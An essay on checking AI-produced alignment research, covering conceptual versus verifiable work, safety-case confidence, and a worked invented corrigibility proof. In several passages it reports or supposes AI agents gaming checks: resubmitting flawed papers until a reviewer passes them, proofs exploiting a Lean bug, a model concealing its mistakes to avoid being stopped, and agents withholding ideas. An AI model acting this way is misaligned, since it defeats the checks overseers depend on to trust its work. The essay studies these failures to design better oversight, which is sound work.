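Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research by how people can check it. They can check some of it with experiments, because a hypothesis has to fit the data and predict new results. In the easiest cases, progress is a number going up. They can check other work with formal methods, and mathematicians were fairly good at judging proofs long before proof assistants existed. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual research. It includes fields like philosophy and long-range forecasting, where people have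 to rely on "just thinking about it" and disagreements can last for centuries.

This resembles the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, but Carlsmith's categories depend on which checks are available, regardless of the skills the work requires. Einstein's theory of relativity required extraordinary conceptual insight, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because experiments and mathematics could test it.

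Carlsmith counts attempts to formalise agency as conceptual alignment research, even though those papers contain a lot of mathematics. That seems right, since Lean can't check whether the definitions capture agency.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the research that experiments and formal methods can check, and proposes using that research to improve how people judge the rest. Most of the improvement would come from the experimental work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could train a model on problems people can grade, test it on harder ones people can still grade, and use the result to predict how it will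 do on problems people can't grade.

These experiments would give useful information about reviewers. But success in string theory might not carry over to defining corrigibility, because only string theory has accepted answers. Carlsmith accepts that ground truth is harder to find in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, and suggests starting with narrow questions that experts agree on.

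### Whether checking brings out good concepts

A critic of this plan replied that ordinary science already depends on conceptual work that experiments don't supply. Some sources say the body reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters in about 1 millisecond, while others say 10. The critic thinks the shorter figure is instead the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two nerve cells. Repeating both experiments would reproduce both numbers, so catching this kind of failure of relevance requires someone to suspect that one experiment measures the wrong thing.

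Carlsmith answered that coming up with the suspicion takes conceptual thinking, but that people could probably test it by experiment once an AI suggested it. The critic wasn't satisfied, and asked how anyone could verify that an AI hasn't left out something important. People can usually check whether a missing idea matters once an AI reviewer names it, but they have no similar check when the reviewer reports that nothing is missing. So being able to verify good concepts doesn't guarantee that an AI will come up with them.

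Carlsmith's best response is that this problem isn't unique to alignment. A company that wants an AI to invent a better model architecture can test each suggestion, but can't tell which good ideas the AI failed to suggest. So companies have a strong commercial reason to get useful ideas out of their models, at least if the models aren't deliberately withholding them. This is a good reply about the number of useful ideas, but it is less reassuring about safety, because one missing consideration can invalidate a whole safety argument, while a company that misses a good architecture can keep using its current one.

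The physics case closely fits the critic's description. Once Oppenheim had compared the linear and nonlinear theories, anyone with the right training could check the objection. Before that, several models and at least one journal had approved the work without identifying the problem, but their approval was poor evidence that there was none.

### Alignment work that looks fine at first glance

John Wentworth, who co-wrote *Natural Latents*, thinks this could be how automated alignment research leads to disaster. The LessWrong post *Anti-Slop Interventions?* quotes his argument. "Slop" is a dismissive word for low-quality AI output that is easy to mass-produce. Wentworth says one of the main difficulties is that it "looks fine at first glance". Proposals for aligning a superintelligence are also hard to verify, because nobody can safely build one to test them. A laboratory could therefore accept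 a plausible proposal that doesn't work, use AI to build much stronger AI, and discover the mistake too late.

The post describes a similar problem on a small scale. When asked to solve technical problems, models produced plausible-looking proofs that assumed the conclusion in one of the steps. The holes took longer to find with better models. These models, such as Claude 3.5 and o1, are now very old, and current ones are far better at proofs. As a safeguard, the post proposes asking the model for a machine-checkable version, which would also catch a circular proof but not a valid proof about the wrong kind of agent.

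A commenter objected that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work well. If its safety ideas only sound good, the commenter argued, its ideas for improving AI should fail too, so it couldn't speed up the development of anything dangerous. The author replied that developers can quickly test whether a change improves a model in the short run, so they throw out the bad suggestions. But they can't test long-term effects as easily, so mistakes about those remain.

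The reply is persuasive about the difference in feedback, and AI's recent success on problems with exact statements is consistent with it. But it doesn't establish how often a laboratory would accept poor alignment work. Such work fools people only at first glance, and a laboratory can decide to look longer. The commenter also pointed out that people can convince themselves of a bad alignment plan without help from AI. If a laboratory intends to go ahead regardless, an honest "I don't know" from the AI won't stop it.

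### Putting a number on confidence

Engineers in other fields have faced a related problem for decades. They write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Some researchers have proposed formulas that calculate confidence in an argument's conclusion from ratings of its parts. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined these proposals and found that the formulas could give implausible results.

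Two simple formulas, not taken from that review, illustrate how this can happen. Suppose the first averages the confidence in each piece of evidence, and a safety case has three weak pieces, each rated 0.2. Adding a theorem that Lean has checked, rated 1, doubles the average to 0.4, even if the theorem has nothing to do with the system. Suppose the second multiplies the ratings instead. If an author rates one step at 0.95 and then explains it more carefully as ten smaller steps, each also rated 0.95, the confidence falls to 0.60.

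Current work on AI safety cases leaves a large role for judgement. Carlsmith thinks any adequate safety case for an AI that does alignment research is at least partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues' estimate that the next agent isn't scheming depends on the same kind of judgement.

Probability theory can still help to show where the judgement goes. Let $T$ mean that the theorem is true, and let $A$ mean that its assumptions hold for the deployed model and its conclusion means what the safety case says it means. Then

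$$P(\text{claim is true})\geq P(T)\cdot P(A\mid T)$$

Multiplying reviewers' confidence in the theorem by their confidence in its relevance gives only a lower limit on their confidence in the claim, because the claim could also be true for other reasons. If they are 99% sure of the theorem and 60% sure of its relevance, the limit is 59.4%. A machine-checked proof that makes them 99.99% sure of the theorem raises the limit only to 60.0%. Without that proof, better evidence about the assumptions that makes them 80% sure of the theorem's relevance raises the limit to 79.2%.

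The 60% estimate of relevance is still someone's opinion, and the formula can't make it more accurate. But readers can dispute it directly if the safety case gives it separately, with the test results behind it. If the safety case gives only a combined figure, readers may assume that the proof supports all of it.

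## Combining the checks in a research programme

Suppose an AI agent writes a 30-page paper on corrigibility. The agent proposes penalising a model during training each time the model ignores a request to stop. The agent defines the compliance rate as the share of these requests that the model obeys, and offers a proof that a large enough penalty makes the rate 100%. The agent concludes that a model trained this way is corrigible.

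This paper and its mistakes are invented, but they show how the checks work together. A research programme could apply seven of them, roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Check | Purpose | Rough cost | When to stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol table and examples | Find terms that are undefined or change meaning | $150 | Every main term has a definition, an example and a non-example | Proposal |
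| Invariance and numerical tests | Find arbitrary choices and false claims | $170 | A counterexample turns up, or the time runs out | Proposal |
| Formal statement, fixed and read by people | Settle what the proof has to prove | $1,200 | Two readers agree that it says what the author means | Established for well-known problems |
| Lean proof | Rule out invalid steps | $300 | Lean accepts a proof, or the money runs out | Established where the library has the definitions |
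| Review by a different AI model | Find gaps between the proof and the text | $300 | Someone has confirmed or answered every objection | In use, without a standard form |
| Expert reading of definitions and assumptions | Judge relevance | $4,800 | Two experts have accepted or disputed each assumption in writing | Established as refereeing |
| Experiment | Test the link to real models | $6,000 plus computing | The number of trials chosen in advance is complete | Proposal for theory papers |

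The hours in these estimates are guesses, but the rates are what Chen and colleagues paid, about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a researcher. The total is about $13,000 per paper, nearly all of it for 84 hours of people's time. For 200 papers, that is $2.6 million and more than eight years of full-time work for one person. A large AI company can easily afford the money, but the time is harder to find because few people are qualified to do the work.

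### The paper goes through

The symbol table shows that the compliance rate is undefined (0/0) for a model that never receives a request, so the agent excludes such models. The agent picks a model that ignores every request as its non-example.

Next, a reviewer tries different ways of counting requests. Suppose a model stops at the first message on one occasion and ignores four messages on another. Its compliance rate is 1/2 if we count occasions and 1/5 if we count messages. The agent decides to count occasions.

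The numerical test finds a more serious problem. The agent's theorem requires the penalty to exceed the largest reward available in a single step. A program that tries small random cases soon finds one with ten steps left, a reward of 1 per step and a penalty of 2. Ignoring the request to stop earns 10 − 2 = 8, while stopping earns nothing. The theorem is therefore false, and the agent changes its condition so that the penalty must exceed the reward for the whole task.

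Two people then read the new statement before anyone tries to prove it. The claim is that if rewards are never negative and add up to at most $M$ over a task, and the penalty $p$ is greater than $M$, then every policy with the highest possible expected reward obeys every request. The readers notice that this is slightly too strong, because a policy can plan to ignore a request it has no chance of receiving without losing any expected reward. They correct the statement by restricting it to requests the policy might receive.

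The proof is now short, and Lean accepts it. The reviewing model, from a different company, objects to a later page where the agent applies the theorem to a trained model. Training rarely finds the best possible policy. Ignoring a request costs a model at least $p-M$ compared with stopping, so a model whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best satisfies

$$P(\text{ignores a request})\leq\frac{\varepsilon}{p-M}$$

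With $M=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, a penalty of 20 limits this chance to 0.5%. A penalty of 10.1 also meets the theorem's condition, but it only limits the chance to 50%.

The experts find the worst problem, which is that the theorem covers only requests that reach the model. Suppose a model has earned 3 of a possible 10 when it makes a mistake that would lead people to stop it. Hiding the mistake could gain it up to 7 more. The penalty removes any gain from ignoring a request, but not the gain from hiding the mistake. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but they don't show that the model is corrigible. The agent has to narrow its conclusion to say only that the model obeys the requests it receives.

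A better non-example in the first step, such as a model that obeys every request and conceals its errors, would have exposed this for about $150. It helps to ask for awkward examples early, and to spend ten minutes considering whether the theorem would matter if true before paying anyone to prove it.

Researchers train one model with the penalty and another without it. They give both models long tasks containing a planted mistake, and record how often each model obeys a request and how often it reports the mistake. If the first model obeys all 300 requests, researchers can be 95% confident that it ignores fewer than about 1% on tasks of this kind. If it also reports fewer mistakes than the second model, the experts' concern was justified.

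### What people already do

Mathematicians have used parts of this sequence on the Erdős problems. The Erdős problems website developed guidance on AI-generated proofs over several months of receiving them. In February 2026 Tao recommended this guidance and said that much of it applied more broadly. He singled out Lean as a source of extra confidence, but warned that a Lean certificate an AI produces without expert supervision can be worthless. For example, a small mistake in the formal statement may let the AI prove the claim "on a technicality".

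The five requirements in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* largely overlap with Buzzard's four questions. The guide adds that if the statement isn't already in Mathlib, a Lean expert has to confirm that the statement matches the author's claim. The Lean Language Reference reserves its strictest procedure, comparator with several kernels, for high-risk situations, and its examples include "unaligned AI".

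Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, came to use several checks. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted what the pair believed was the first open Erdős problem solved by a language model working alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. That search found no earlier solution to the pair's next success, Problem 728, and Barreto had an AI tool called Aristotle check the logic formally.

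Price routinely gives a chatbot's solution to a fresh instance of the chatbot for criticism and repeats this until the solution looks workable. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result their swarms produced. A fresh instance doesn't have the earlier defence of the argument in its context, but it misses the same kinds of error. For this reason, one attempt at First Proof, described in *10 Problems*, used models from a different family to grade each proof.

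Benchmarks also normally settle the formal statement before proof attempts begin. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 open conjectures and gave AI systems up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each one in Lean. They took 50 of the formal statements from a public library. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, checked each one against the original problem.

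Their results also show why running out of money shouldn't count against a theorem. The best of five systems, GPT-6 Astra, resolved only 3% of the conjectures, but people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 (Epoch AI, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom add that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it because Mathlib lacks a standard result the argument needs. If our agent had run out of money, it would have been sensible to mark the theorem as unformalised and send its written proof to the experts.

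All these examples involved a statement that people cared about before AI was used, which alignment theory lacks. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) began, Timothy Chow distinguished a Lean proof of a famous conjecture from a claim that Lean has validated some "random" lemma in a preprint. Chow thought the second was considerably harder to handle, because an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean statement matches the lemma, and he suggested setting such claims aside for the time being. A programme of automated alignment research can't set them aside, because nearly all its theorems will be of this kind.

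### Why a second check adds less than it seems

Suppose a collection of papers contains 100 defects and the first check catches 80% of them, leaving 20. If a second, independent check catches 70%, it finds 14 of those 20, and 6 remain.

Suppose a set of papers contains 100 defects, and the first check catches 80% of them and the second 70%. If the checks are independent, the second catches 14 of the 20 defects the first missed, leaving 6. But the defects that get past the first check are often the hard ones. If the second check catches only 20% of those, it finds 4, and 16 remain. Its overall catch rate could still be 70%, with 66 of its 70 catches duplicating the first check's. Someone who tested the two checks separately would measure 80% and 70% in both cases, so it is more useful to measure how many defects the second check finds among those the first missed.

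Combining checks helps more if they examine different things. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports a test with 27 defects planted in material for medical papers. An AI reviewer with a single general prompt found 11, including five of six mistakes in naming reporting guidelines but only one of five in the code. Simple rule-based checks found all 27, but the rules covered the same kinds of defect that the researchers had planted, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the checks would perform on other kinds. Still, many of the defects weren't in the prose, and a second reviewer reading the same prose would have missed them too.

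People can also use a weak check to decide where to look. When *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested AI models as auditors of formal statements, the models caught most of the defective statements but also flagged many sound ones. They were better at detecting mismatched definitions than at judging whether the Lean code preserved the mathematical intent. Their audits are accurate enough for choosing which statements an expert should read first, but not for replacing the expert.

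### Estimating what is left

A programme can estimate how many defects its checks have missed by planting some of its own. Suppose researchers plant 40 errors in a collection of papers. The reviewers find 30 of them, along with 15 genuine defects. They caught 75% of the planted errors, so if genuine defects are equally easy to find,

$$\text{genuine defects}\approx 15\times\frac{40}{30}=20$$

and 5 remain. With only 40 planted errors, luck matters. The data are consistent with a catch rate anywhere between about 60% and 86%, which would leave between 2 and 10.

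The assumption about difficulty matters much more. If genuine defects are half as likely to be caught as planted ones, reviewers catch 37.5% of them, so there are 40 in total and 25 remain. Such a gap is realistic, since Teo and colleagues' review system caught planted contradictions in main claims more than four times as often as it caught the stated errors in withdrawn papers. Those two tests differed in other ways, but if the same ratio applied here, more than 70 genuine defects would remain.

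Another method estimates the total number of errors without planting any. It comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers have long used it too, treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch. If two inspectors find $n_1$ and $n_2$ defects, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is $n_1n_2/m$.

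In the independent case above, the checks find 80 and 70 defects, with 56 in common. The estimate is $80\times70/56=100$, which is correct. In the other case, the checks share a blind spot. They still find 80 and 70 defects, but with 66 in common, so the estimate is about 85. Together they have found 84, so by this estimate about one defect remains, when there are really 16.

Mistakes in matching the lists have the opposite effect. If two reviewers describe the same defect so differently that nobody notices the match, the counted overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops a method for cases where nobody has recorded the overlap, but finds that the estimate is more precise when the overlap is known.

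Planting errors seems the better method for a safety assessment because it measures how often all the checks fail together. Its weakness is that the planted errors may not resemble real ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by copying errors from real cases, such as a missing assumption or a term that changes meaning. They should also report the estimate under more than one assumption about how hard the errors are to catch.

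### Evidence that fails together

Checking each paper well doesn't show how much a collection of papers proves. Because they all rely on one theory, the ten papers in Bowkis and colleagues' example could each pass all seven checks and together provide little more evidence than one.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. For example, suppose three results are each wrong half the time, and the number of wrong results is always odd. Knowing whether one is wrong gives no information about either of the others taken alone. If the three were independent, they would all be right 12.5% of the time, but here at least one is always wrong.

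The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence how training changes it, every paper that assumed this couldn't happen fails at once.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from research on safety cases. These diagrams record how some uncertainties depend on others, but they include only the dependencies someone thought of. The first check in the sequence could supply many of these if each paper's symbol table also listed its assumptions. The programme could then merge the lists and count how many results rely on an assumption such as "training gets close to the best possible policy". If 60 papers rely on the same assumption, it is worth testing in its own experiment.

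Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing review on whole collections of papers. A red team would prompt an agent to hide errors in the papers, and a blue team, with help from agents, would try to find them. The project would record which errors escape and which review procedures work best. This could test whether review catches mistakes that can't occur in a single paper, such as counting the same evidence five times across five papers.

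The proposal includes no results, so it is unclear how well any review team would do. An agent told to hide errors may also produce different errors from those an agent makes by accident. If the hidden errors are harder to find, the test gives a usefully conservative estimate of the team's performance, but in real work the team could still miss a strange mistake that nobody would think to plant.

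### Training against the checks

The obvious objection to a fixed sequence of checks is that rewarding agents for papers that pass will train them to use any method that gets a paper through, including tricks.

An early example is DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs. In the discussion that Rute began, Niels Voss recalled that some of the proofs published with the system were invalid because they relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. When a certain command failed, Lean could silently insert `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Listing the axioms would have caught this. It isn't clear that training taught the system to use the bug, but training that rewards any proof Lean accepts would reinforce proofs that used the bug as much as valid ones.

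Even an honest reviewer becomes a weaker check if agents can keep resubmitting. If the reviewer has a random 5% chance of passing a flawed paper each time, an agent that submits the same one 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through. Retrying like this was the most common way that Chen and colleagues' agents cheated, and one agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of this kind. A programme should therefore limit resubmissions and count every attempt, including failures.

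The usual solution is to keep some checks out of training, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmarks. They never mentioned the benchmarks in the agents' instructions and used the operating system to block the agents' access to them.

Their procedure shows how a hidden check stops being an independent test once it is used to choose between methods. They took the leading methods on the leaderboard and picked the one with the best hidden score for further testing. Picking the highest score favours methods that scored well by luck, so for those methods they treated the hidden benchmark as part of the selection and used the Petri audit, which they had not used to select anything, as the real test.

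A theory programme could do the same by sending a random tenth of its papers to experts whose verdicts never reach the agents or affect their rewards. If a growing share of papers passes the ordinary checks but the experts rate them no better, the agents are probably just learning to pass the checks. The programme then has to change its training, but not by adjusting it until the experts approve, because that would make their verdicts another target.

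Hidden checks can fail if an agent guesses what the experts look for. Experts who share a blind spot with the ordinary reviewers also won't notice that training has exploited it. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

It still makes sense to reward agents for passing checks, because an agent that learns to include definitions, examples and formal proofs is easier to supervise, even if it also learns some tricks. The risk that it learns to pass without doing the work is low when people have read a fixed formal statement and several kernels check the proof, because the easiest way to pass is usually to prove the theorem. The risk is much higher when the check is a reviewer's opinion that a definition "captures corrigibility", so that opinion is probably the best one to keep out of training.

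### What the sequence would throw away

Strict checks also reject good work. If each of the seven checks independently stops 10% of sound papers, together they stop 52%. They would stop unfinished ideas even more often. Dirac's delta function would have failed the first check, since no function fits its description.

The simplest remedy is to apply the full sequence only to results that a safety assessment relies on. Other results can circulate as sketches, each labelled with the checks it has passed. Similarly, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, referees in First Proof's second round could ask for minor or major revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it.

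Limited evidence suggests that agents benefit from sharing work in progress. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's findings on sycophancy, the proportion of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and a monitor had approved the methods being shared, so the result is only weak evidence about sharing unchecked theory.

Sharing sketches is also risky, because an agent may cite an unchecked lemma as established. A programme can prevent this by giving each result a status no higher than the weakest result it depends on. A paper that takes its main definition from a sketch would then still count as a sketch, even if its Lean proof were perfect.

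Nobody will reread most of the rejected papers, so the programme won't know what it is losing unless it measures that too. Experts could read a random 20 of the rejected papers each quarter. If four contain something worth developing, the early checks are probably too strict, and the programme can loosen them without changing what it requires of a safety assessment.
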